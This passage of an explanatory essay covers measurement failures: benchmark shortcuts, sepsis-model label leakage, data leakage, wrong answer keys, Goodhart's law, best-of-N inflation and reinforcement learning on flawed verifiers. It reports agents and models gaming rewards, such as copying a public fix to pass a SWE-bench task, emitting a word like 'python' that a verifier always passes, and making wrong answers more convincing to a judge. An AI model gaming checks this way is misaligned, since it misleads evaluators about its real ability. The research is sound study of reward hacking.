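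Shao and colleagues argue that a search can invalidate a measurement even when it breaks no rules. It is useful to know whether a model can explain a piece of chemistry with the literature to hand, and also whether it can derive that chemistry itself, but a score of 0.85 that came from transcription is evidence only of the first ability. If a tester adds web search to FrontierScience, the result is no longer a valid measure of independent reasoning.

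This argument establishes false success but not exploitation, because an agent that would have searched the same way if nobody were scoring it is not exploiting the score. However, developers also train agents with rewards. If finding a source paper earned more reward than solving the problem, training could have taught the agent to look for papers, and that would be exploitation even if nobody had prohibited looking for them.

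The audit cannot distinguish these possibilities because it examined finished runs and did not vary the reward. Distinguishing them would require training a second copy of the model on a corrected reward that gives no credit for transcription. If the goal is independent derivation, the flagged runs are false successes, but without that comparison it is unclear how many of them are exploitation.

Whether the instructions prohibit a shortcut matters for judging the agent's conduct. In a task from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, an agent had to add a feature to Open Library, a public book catalogue. The task's name included the ID of the public change that had already added the feature. The agent downloaded the project's history, found the change and copied its files. A programmer at work would often be right to do the same. If the instructions had told the agent not to consult later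 versions of the project, copying the files would have been disobedient. Either way, the score would be equally poor evidence that the agent could write the feature itself.

### Labels that record a suspicion

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage the body's own organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to predict it. One widely used program, the Epic sepsis model, reads a patient's electronic record every 20 minutes and produces a risk score from 0 to 100. The record includes the actions of doctors and nurses, so once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the model can use that order in its prediction.

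*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the model's accuracy came after clinicians had begun to act. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. Its main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

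| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all stays involved sepsis, so a flag that was right 5% of the time gave clinicians almost no information. Counting only predictions made before patients met the formal criteria was not strict enough, because in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had already ordered at least one of the tests or treatments by then.

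The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 comes only partly from the model's reliance on clinicians' actions. Earlier predictions are also harder because the record contains less information. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without using any orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. If the lack of information lowered both models' AUROC by the same amount, the remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much the Epic model depended on clinicians' actions.

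The method may also have understated both models' performance, because it used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis often reached the cut-off within hours, while others could accumulate scores for days.

A test order is not a diagnosis, so a warning between the test and the treatment might still help. Kamran and colleagues also ran the analysis on predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, regardless of whether diagnostic tests had already been ordered. The AUROC was 0.55, still only slightly better than chance.

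Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, and it performs much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that under a standard definition called Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test.

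These results cannot be compared directly with the 2024 figures. Both newer studies included people who visited an emergency department and went home, many of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, Dutta and colleagues found an overall AUROC of only 0.75. The new version is still a real improvement, because Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same visits and the old one did worse at every site.

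The label has a deeper problem that excluding late predictions does not solve. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated is therefore labelled as not having it. If a model correctly raised the alarm for this patient, the alarm would count as a false positive, even though this is where a warning would be most valuable.

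The label can also put the onset too late. In a survey in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read accounts of real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. Their average choice was 7.0 hours before the onset recorded under Sepsis-3. At two of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the model's typical correct warning came less than five hours before the recorded onset. Some warnings that count as early may therefore come after a clinician reading the same record would have started antibiotics.

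A model in active use can affect its own labels. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help classify the patient as having sepsis. This makes the metric circular as well as pre-labelled. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the risk, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after their sites adopted the new version. Dutta and colleagues avoided it by hiding the scores from clinicians, as AT&T hid its test results from managers.

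These details are easy to lose when researchers combine studies. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review of such models, reports an average AUROC of 0.926 for 22 studies that made predictions more than four hours ahead. Because their definitions varied, some of those studies may have counted the hours back from the onset of sepsis and others from its confirmation by clinicians. The average therefore does not show how often the models detected sepsis before doctors did.

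### Data leakage in science

The sepsis problem belongs to a family of errors that machine learning researchers have long called data leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts, which arises from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. In the published version of that survey, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They identified eight types, which fall into three groups:

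- **Poor separation of training and test data.** Researchers may have no separate test data, prepare the two sets together, use both sets to choose the model's inputs, or leave copies of the same record in both.
- **Illegitimate inputs.** The model uses information that gives the answer away, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure.
- **Unsuitable test data.** The training data may come from a later period than the test data, the two sets may contain related records (such as two scans of one patient), or the test sample may differ from the population of interest.

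Whether an input is legitimate depends on the model's purpose. Antibiotic orders are not legitimate inputs to a model meant to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis, but a hospital could reasonably use them to count last year's sepsis cases.

Leakage can change a scientific conclusion as well as a score. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in studies that used complex machine learning models to predict civil wars, the models had no substantial advantage over logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. Researchers in the field had come to believe that the complex models were far better.

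By May 2024, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a Princeton University online list that continues the survey, had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields. The count depends on which fields have checked their own work, most of which are medical, so it is not an estimate of how common leakage is. The pair suggest in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an article in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that the true number is far higher. They write that in many fields, researchers who look for leakage systematically find it in most of the studies they sample.

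### Wrong answer keys

Leaks let a system score well by matching a correct label without having the intended ability. When the label is wrong, the system has to give a wrong answer to match it. Suppose a question asks how many prime numbers are less than 20. The correct answer is 8, but the person who wrote the key forgot that 2 is prime and put 7.

| Answer | Reward r | Real success r\* |
|---|---|---|
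| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |

The program that compares the answers with the key works as intended, but it grades both answers incorrectly. In training, GRPO would therefore reinforce the 7 and discourage the 8.

Such errors are common even in popular datasets. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 11% of the solutions in HumanEval and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. Annotation errors were also found in 62% of a sample of Text2SQL tasks, in which a model turns a question in everyday language into a database query.

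These percentages are not the rates of wrong scores, because some faulty annotations may still lead to the right verdict, for example if a flawed query happens to return the correct data. HumanEval scores programs by running tests, so a bug in a reference solution does the most harm when developers run that solution to generate the expected results of new tests.

Errors in an answer key can make the less accurate of two systems score higher. If 11% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that is always right scores 89%. A system that scores 95% must have matched the key's wrong answers on at least 6% of the questions, yet it ranks above the system that is always right. It may reproduce the misconceptions of the people who wrote the key, or it may have been trained on the key, as some models probably were with well-known mathematics benchmarks.

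The same faults can mislead researchers who deliberately train models on wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that needed incorrect labels, so the researchers used a model's answers that had been marked wrong. But 16.4% of those answers turned out to be correct. Either the original key was incomplete or the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. A model trained on this set would learn partly from correct labels, which could make it seem better at tolerating wrong ones than it is.

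## Selection without strategy

A score can overstate success simply because it was used to choose the winner, even if the metric is right on average and nobody tries to fool it. Suppose a company tests 100 applicants and hires the one with the highest mark. Every applicant answers honestly, and the test is as likely to err upwards as downwards. The winner is probably able but probably also lucky, so the mark is likely to be too high.

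### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the usual name for what happens when people use a metric to guide their decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a metric can diverge from the goal it stands for. They imagine a regulator who has a goal but can observe only the metric, and accepts only cases that score above a threshold.

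| Variant | What goes wrong | Example | Needs an opposing agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | The applicant with the top mark guessed well | No |
| Extremal | The usual link between metric and goal fails at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for | No |
| Causal | The regulator's own action breaks the link | A large wind farm slows the wind it was built to catch | No |
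| Adversarial | Someone with other goals responds to the metric | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | Yes |

Only the adversarial variant requires an opposing agent. Selection by score is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants, while the causal variant requires the regulator to intervene in the system. The variants often occur together, and an adversary can make any of the other three worse.

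### The best of 100 candidates

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Let V be a candidate's true value and let the score be M = V + noise. Assume that V and the noise are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. Let b be the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates:

b = var(V) ÷ (var(V) + var(noise)).

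Now split the true value into b·M and a remainder, V − b·M. The covariance of the remainder with the score is cov(V, M) − b·var(M). Because the noise is independent of V, cov(V, M) equals var(V) and var(M) equals var(V) + var(noise), so the covariance is zero. For variables like these, zero covariance means independence. The score therefore carries no information about the remainder, which averages zero, and the expected true value of a candidate who scores m is

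E[V | M = m] = m · var(V) ÷ (var(V) + var(noise)).

If V and the noise both have a variance of 1, b is one half. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 3.55, of which about 1.77 is true value and the rest is noise.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
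|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Searching more candidates finds a better one, but its score also overstates its true value by more. Choosing by score still beats choosing at random, which would yield an average true value of 0, while a perfectly informed choice among 100 would average 2.51. More noise raises the winner's expected score and lowers its expected true value. If the noise has a variance of 3 instead of 1, the best of 100 has an expected score of about 5.02 and an expected true value of 1.25.

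Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. The paper describes managers who estimate the value of several projects, choose the one with the highest estimate and are then disappointed. In its simplest example, three projects are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so the manager should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment shrinks when the projects' true values are further apart, because luck then has less influence on which one the manager chooses.

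Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates before choosing, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the normal example, this means multiplying each score by b. The adjustment lowers the scores without changing the winner if the noise is the same for every candidate, but it can change the winner if the noise differs. Suppose true values have a variance of 1, one candidate scores 3 on a test whose noise has a variance of 1, and another scores 4 on a test whose noise has a variance of 3. Their expected true values are 1.5 and 1.0, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice. The adjustment requires knowing how noisy each score is, which designers often have to estimate too.

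### Keeping the answer a judge likes

Developers often have a model answer the same question several times and keep the answer that a verifier or judge scores highest. This is called best-of-N selection, and it does not change the model.

The agent described earlier succeeds in 20% of its attempts, but 43% pass a miscalibrated verifier. If it makes 16 attempts at each task and a passing one is selected, its score rises to almost 100%, because at least one attempt passes more than 99.9% of the time. Its true success rate rises only to 44%, the share of passing attempts that are real successes. Selection therefore widens the gap between the score and the true success rate from 23 percentage points to about 56, although neither the agent nor the verifier has changed.

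Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect with a real model. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems. The same model then judged the programs without seeing a correct solution or any test results. Zhou ran hidden tests on every program to find out which ones worked.

Letting the judge choose from 16 programs per problem instead of one raised its pass rate from about 47% to about 88%, but the share of chosen programs that worked barely changed, from 27% to 29%. The gap between the pass rate and the true success rate therefore grew from 20 percentage points to 58.8 (95% confidence interval 50.6 to 66.9).

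Selection more than doubled real success in the invented example but added almost nothing in Zhou's experiment. A likely reason is that the example treats all tasks as equally difficult. Real problems vary in difficulty, and if all 16 attempts at one are wrong, the judge cannot pick a working program. It can still pick a wrong program that looks right, and 16 attempts give it more such programs to choose from.

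A larger judge from the same model family reduced the gap at 16 programs to 37.8 points. Zhou reduced it further, to 22.7 points, by making this judge write its own solution before assessing the program. The same instruction raised the smaller judge's gap from 58.8 to 63.7 points, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The inflation also occurred in mathematics, where another model judging its own answers to 30 problems from the AIME 2024 competition produced a gap of 34.8 points.

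Zhou also trained models on their own judgements, which changed the answers themselves. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning. Over two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou held the judge fixed, it accepted many more of the trained model's wrong answers than of the original model's. Training had made the errors more convincing, which is exploitation in the sense used here, whereas best-of-N selection only picked convincing errors from a fixed pool.

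*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a study of training on weak software tests, cites the best-of-N result to support the view that a flawed reward selects errors a model already makes. The result shows that selection alone can inflate a score, but not that selection accounts for all the inflation in training, and Zhou's own training runs suggest that it does not.

### How weak methods spread

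Best-of-N selection happens once. If the winners are copied with small variations and selection repeats, the candidates themselves change over time. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled this process in a population of research laboratories that never cheat.

Their model has 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which only 10% are true. Each laboratory has a level of power, W, which is the chance that it detects a true hypothesis, and a level of effort, e, which represents the care it takes to avoid false positives. The chance that it wrongly confirms a false hypothesis is

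α = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W)·e).

At the start, power is 0.8 and effort is 75, so α is 0.05. Effort also takes time, so a laboratory begins a new study at each step with probability 1 − 0.2·log₁₀(e), which is about 0.63 when effort is 75 and 1 when effort is at its minimum of 1. Journals publish every positive result from a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

After each step, one laboratory closes and a new one replaces it. The new laboratory copies the methods of whichever of ten randomly chosen laboratories has the most credit from publications, sometimes with a small random change. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times for each set of conditions, with a million steps in each run.

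With power held constant and effort free to vary, effort fell and false discoveries multiplied. Laboratories that put in less effort published more, so new laboratories copied them more often. The formulas give the size of the change between the starting effort and the minimum.

| Per laboratory, per step | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of confirming a false hypothesis | 5% | 67% |
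| True findings published | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| False findings published | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

Each laboratory publishes more true findings than before because it works faster. But false findings increase about 21-fold, so a paper picked at random is far more likely to report a false one. The metric caused this increase, which counts as exploitation even though no researcher planned it.

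Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, with laboratories repeating published studies. A laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from the paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. A simpler version of the model suggests why. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average than careless ones, but a few careless laboratories escaped detection by luck and had the highest totals. New laboratories copy the top performers, so careless methods could spread despite doing worse on average.

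The model shows that the process is possible, not that it explains the state of any real science. For evidence from practice, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24% and showed no sign of improving, despite decades of advice to run larger studies. Selection could produce this pattern, but so could researchers who knowingly choose quick studies to advance their careers. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that the evidence cannot show how much each contributes.

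In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and reproduced four of its five figures. The fifth differed because a coding error in the original had kept laboratories from acting on their own replication rates. In the corrected version, laboratories briefly did almost nothing but careless replications, which were easy to publish. They later returned to new hypotheses, and effort still collapsed.

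Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, dispute that the decline is inevitable. In the original model, effort helps a laboratory only to avoid false positives. Stewart and Plotkin let effort also improve the choice of hypothesis, for example through careful reading or better theory. The chance that a hypothesis is true becomes

P(true) = (b₀ + b₁·(e − 1)) ÷ e,

where b₀ is the chance with minimum effort and b₁ is the highest chance that effort can achieve. With b₀ at 1% and b₁ at 25%, raising effort from 1 to 5 lifts the chance from 1% to about 20%.

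Under these conditions, effort rose in the simulations and false positives stayed close to the lowest rate the methods allowed, even without replication. A laboratory that cut corners tested more false hypotheses, so as long as its tests remained strict, it had fewer positive results to publish. But effort declined when every laboratory could, without effort, get hypotheses that had a 25% chance of being true.

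This reply limits the original claim but does not refute it. The low-effort outcome remains stable in Stewart and Plotkin's model, so a field whose effort has already fallen far enough would stay at low effort. The better outcome also requires fairly reliable methods. With the figures above and no replication, it disappears if even the most careful laboratory would confirm more than about 8% of false hypotheses. Selection by publication count therefore does damage when carelessness is the easiest way to publish more, but much less when the work that produces publications also produces true findings.

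### Is this what Goodhart meant?

Goodhart was concerned with economic policy, where banks and traders can change their behaviour once a government starts to control a number. The 100 applicants did not respond to anything, so their case may not belong under Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what the law originally described.

The word "collapse" is also a poor fit. In the normal example, each extra point of score goes with half a point more true value on average, at every level, so selecting harder always brings a better winner on average. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* reserves the term "proxy failure" for cases where pushing up the metric eventually makes the true outcome worse, which the regressional effect never does by itself. In one of its examples, the true value of a situation is its happiness plus its beauty, and limited resources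 force a trade-off between them. Someone who starts with 3 units of each and maximises only happiness ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25.

The correlation between score and true value does weaken among the top scorers, however. In the normal example, it is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers, because their scores are so similar that luck accounts for most of the differences in true value. A designer who adopted the metric because of the 0.71 correlation would find it much less useful for ranking the candidates who matter most.

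*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) uses "proxy failure" much more broadly than Neth does. It applies the term to any system that rewards or selects on the basis of an imperfect measure, if that creates pressure for the measure to drift away from the goal. This pressure arises only when the measure has consequences for whatever it scores and there are ways to raise the measure that do not serve the goal equally well.

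John and colleagues open with a case of deliberate gaming but argue that the same process needs no intention. In the opening case, French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails in 1902, and some residents bred rats to collect it. In the paper's account of addiction, the brain uses dopamine as a rough measure of how valuable an action is. A drug raises dopamine directly, which strengthens the brain's tendency to seek the drug whatever it does to the person's health. Neither the competing patterns in the brain nor peacocks, whose tails serve as a proxy for the quality of their offspring, can plan to cheat.

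This account fits the laboratories well, and John and colleagues cite that study as an example. It also allows for Stewart and Plotkin's result, because it treats failure as a pressure that other forces can hold back and as often only partial. It is less convincing as a general law. John and colleagues propose that more complex systems offer more ways to raise a measure without serving the goal, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

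The hiring test fits the broad account less well. The company selects by an imperfect measure, but only once, and the applicants don't change. If the winner took a second, independent test, the expected mark would be 1.77, with no inflation from selection. Retesting a top laboratory would correct the record of its own findings, but it would not undo the spread of its methods to other laboratories. Calling both cases Goodhart's law does no harm as long as the person repairing the metric knows whether the candidates have changed.

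## Training on a flawed reward

Training can make a verifier's errors more common, make them rarer, or leave them at roughly the level they had before training. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, much as selection spread careless methods among the simulated laboratories, and some errors grow until almost every answer is a false success. Others shrink as the model improves. The outcome depends less on how often the verifier errs than on what determines when it errs.

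### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's errors random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, a verifier that passes one in five wrong answers by chance makes random errors. Errors are systematic if they depend on something else about the question or answer, such as a format or keyword.

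Gupta and Joshi further divide systematic errors by whether the policy can cause them. They call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A wrong entry in an answer key affects one question, and a model that learns the wrong answer gains nothing on other questions. A judge that passes any reply containing a certain phrase is more dangerous, because a model can put the phrase in every reply.

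If the reward's errors are random, every kind of wrong answer is equally likely to pass, so the share of wrong answers that pass stays constant during training. The policy can shift towards a particular kind of failure only if systematic errors make that kind more likely to pass.

### Why the sign of J matters

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to a model trained with GRPO. Take a single question, and let p be the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The average reward is the pass rate q from earlier, with 1 − p as the true success rate:

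q = TPR·(1 − p) + FPR·p = TPR − J·p.

Each reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)), and an answer's advantage is (r − q) ÷ σ. Correct answers earn TPR on average, which gives them an average advantage of

(TPR − q) ÷ σ = J·p ÷ σ.

Wrong answers earn FPR on average, which gives them

(FPR − q) ÷ σ = −J·(1 − p) ÷ σ.

The advantage of correct answers minus that of incorrect answers is J ÷ σ. Since σ is always positive, the sign of J determines whether training favours correct or incorrect answers.

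In the earlier example, a model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts scores 43% on a verifier with a J of 0.65. With σ at about 0.50, correct answers get an average advantage of +1.05 and wrong answers get −0.26. More than half of the answers that pass are wrong, yet training still favours correct answers because the verifier rejects 70% of the wrong ones.

The next step is to turn the advantage gap into a change in p. In the simplest version, the model has one adjustable number z, and p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), so raising z makes wrong answers more likely. After each sampled answer, the algorithm changes z in proportion to two things: the answer's advantage, and how strongly z affects the logarithm of that answer's probability. That effect is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a correct one. Wrong answers occur with probability p and correct ones with probability 1 − p, so the average change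 in z is proportional to

p·(1 − p)·(advantage of wrong answers − advantage of correct answers) = −p(1 − p)·J ÷ σ.

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With t for training time and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the share of wrong answers follows the equation

dp/dt = −η · (J ÷ σ) · [p(1 − p)]².

Every quantity on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives some correct and some wrong answers. That leaves three regimes:

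- **J above 0.** The share of wrong answers falls towards zero.
- **J equal to 0.** Correct and wrong answers pass equally often, and training has no average effect on their shares. A reward decided by a coin toss belongs here.
- **J below 0.** Wrong answers pass more often than correct ones and eventually take over.

A high false-positive rate does not by itself cause training to make the model worse. A verifier that passes 90% of wrong answers and 95% of correct ones has a J of 0.05, so the model would still improve, though very slowly. Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise as "rate, not fate" and estimate that training takes roughly twice as long when J is 0.5 as when it is 1.

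In this setting, training carries the verifier's errors along without exploiting them. As failures become rarer, false successes fall in the same proportion.

The favourable outcome assumes unlimited training with no constraint on the model. Rad and colleagues show that adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model makes p settle where the reward and the penalty balance. If J is above 0, p settles below its starting value but above zero, and generally settles higher when J is smaller. Random errors can then reduce the final accuracy, however long training lasts.

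### Flipping verdicts at random

To test the three regimes, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. They checked each program with a set of tests and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each condition had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt.

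| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Accuracy rose when J was above 0 and hardly moved when it was 0. A J of −0.1, only slightly worse than a coin toss, destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The runs were too short to establish whether noisy and clean rewards lead to the same final accuracy, and Rad and colleagues leave that open.

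The formula may explain why the two conditions with a J of 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart. At the model's initial success rate, σ is about 0.19 with false rejections and 0.44 with false passes, so the advantage gap J ÷ σ is about 1.6 with false rejections and 0.7 with false passes. The model should therefore learn faster at first from the verifier that makes false rejections.

Other experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey only partly fit the theory. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was still positive, at 0.4. The sign of J therefore doesn't fully predict how training turns out, even when the errors are random.

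### When the verdict depends on the answer

The derivation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, whatever it contains. Rad and colleagues guaranteed this by flipping verdicts at random. However, if a real test suite passes a faulty program once, it will pass that program every time.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers to a question are correct, 10% contain a mistake that always passes, and 70% contain mistakes that never pass. The verifier passes every correct answer and one in eight wrong answers, so J is 0.875. If the verifier's errors were random, training would eliminate wrong answers. But here the undetected mistakes earn the same reward as the correct answers. If training strengthens both in proportion, they keep their ratio of two to one, and the model ends up with 67% correct answers and 33% wrong answers that pass. Since every remaining wrong answer passes,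 J is then 0 and the model stops improving.

Egashira and colleagues studied verifier errors on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could always compute the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 256 answers at each step. They added one kind of error at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier, then tested the trained models on 500 new sums.

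| Verifier used in training | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
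| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting answers in a common format did little damage because the models learned to write their answers another way. In a more extreme test, a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, and Qwen began answering in Chinese. Accepting nearly correct answers was more harmful. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. In most groups, every answer then received the same reward, which left little to learn from, and accuracy levelled off.

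In the "python" experiment, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 20% before training to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training on a perfect verifier. If the errors had been random, the equation would have predicted no decline, because the verifier passed every correct answer and J therefore could not fall below 0.

At the start of training, an ordinary answer is right about one time in five, so its average reward is about 0.2, while an answer containing "python" always gets a reward of 1. A model can also learn to write a particular word in a few updates, but it gets sums right only by learning to calculate. Training therefore favours the word first. The effect on accuracy then depends on the kind of answer that comes with the word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and mostly did the sum as usual, while models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed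 by a made-up output.

### Trigger frequency and conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues relate the outcome to two quantities that a researcher can measure before training. One is the initial trigger frequency, the share of the untrained model's answers that contain the trigger. The other is conditional advantage, which shows whether answers with the trigger tend to be better or worse than the rest. To calculate it, they work out the advantage A\* that each answer would receive from a perfect verifier and take the average over the answers that contain the trigger t:

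C(t) = average of A\* over the answers containing t.

It is positive if those answers are right more often than the other answers to the same questions, and negative if they are right less often.

They tested the idea on OLMo with 51 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. For each phrase, they trained a separate model with a verifier that also passed any answer containing that phrase. These four phrases illustrate the pattern.

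| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage, such as "add 776.7711 to the result", spread along with correct work. The model still did the arithmetic but stopped improving once nearly every output passed. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage did no harm, because correct answers also earned rewards and displaced them. But training reinforced common ones before the model had learned to calculate. One of these, "Reason step by", came from the prompt's instructions, and the model rewarded for it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

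The same fault can make training collapse for one model without affecting another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, and its learning curve resembled the one with a perfect verifier. The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" produced a false pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit it. This is probably because correct answers are rewarded every time, so an improving model soon gets more reward from doing the arithmetic than from writing "python".

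A verifier that makes fewer errors can produce worse training results. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that it rewarded wrong answers on only one side of the true value. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the results worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed the model's guesses towards that side.

Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step largely turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the models still kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

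Researchers planted these errors in a simple task so that they could track them exactly. A 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed the same delays, plateaus and collapse, so size alone did not remove the problem. But real verifiers have many faults at once, and few are as easy to trigger as one that takes only a single word.

### Training on real software tests

Zhang studied the faults that came with an existing test suite. The MBPP collection of short Python tasks has about three tests per task, and an extended version called MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang trained pairs of initially identical models on the same 250 tasks with the same random seeds and settings. One model in each pair was rewarded using the original tests and the other using only the extra tests. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and Zhang repeated it with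 two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

This is close to the comparison with a repaired metric that would separate inherited false success from exploitation. Zhang also preregistered part of the analysis, writing down the questions and criteria before the relevant data existed. The other claims deserve less confidence because they are exploratory, meaning that Zhang formulated the analysis after seeing the data. The figures are for the Qwen model unless the table lists another model.

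| Finding | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
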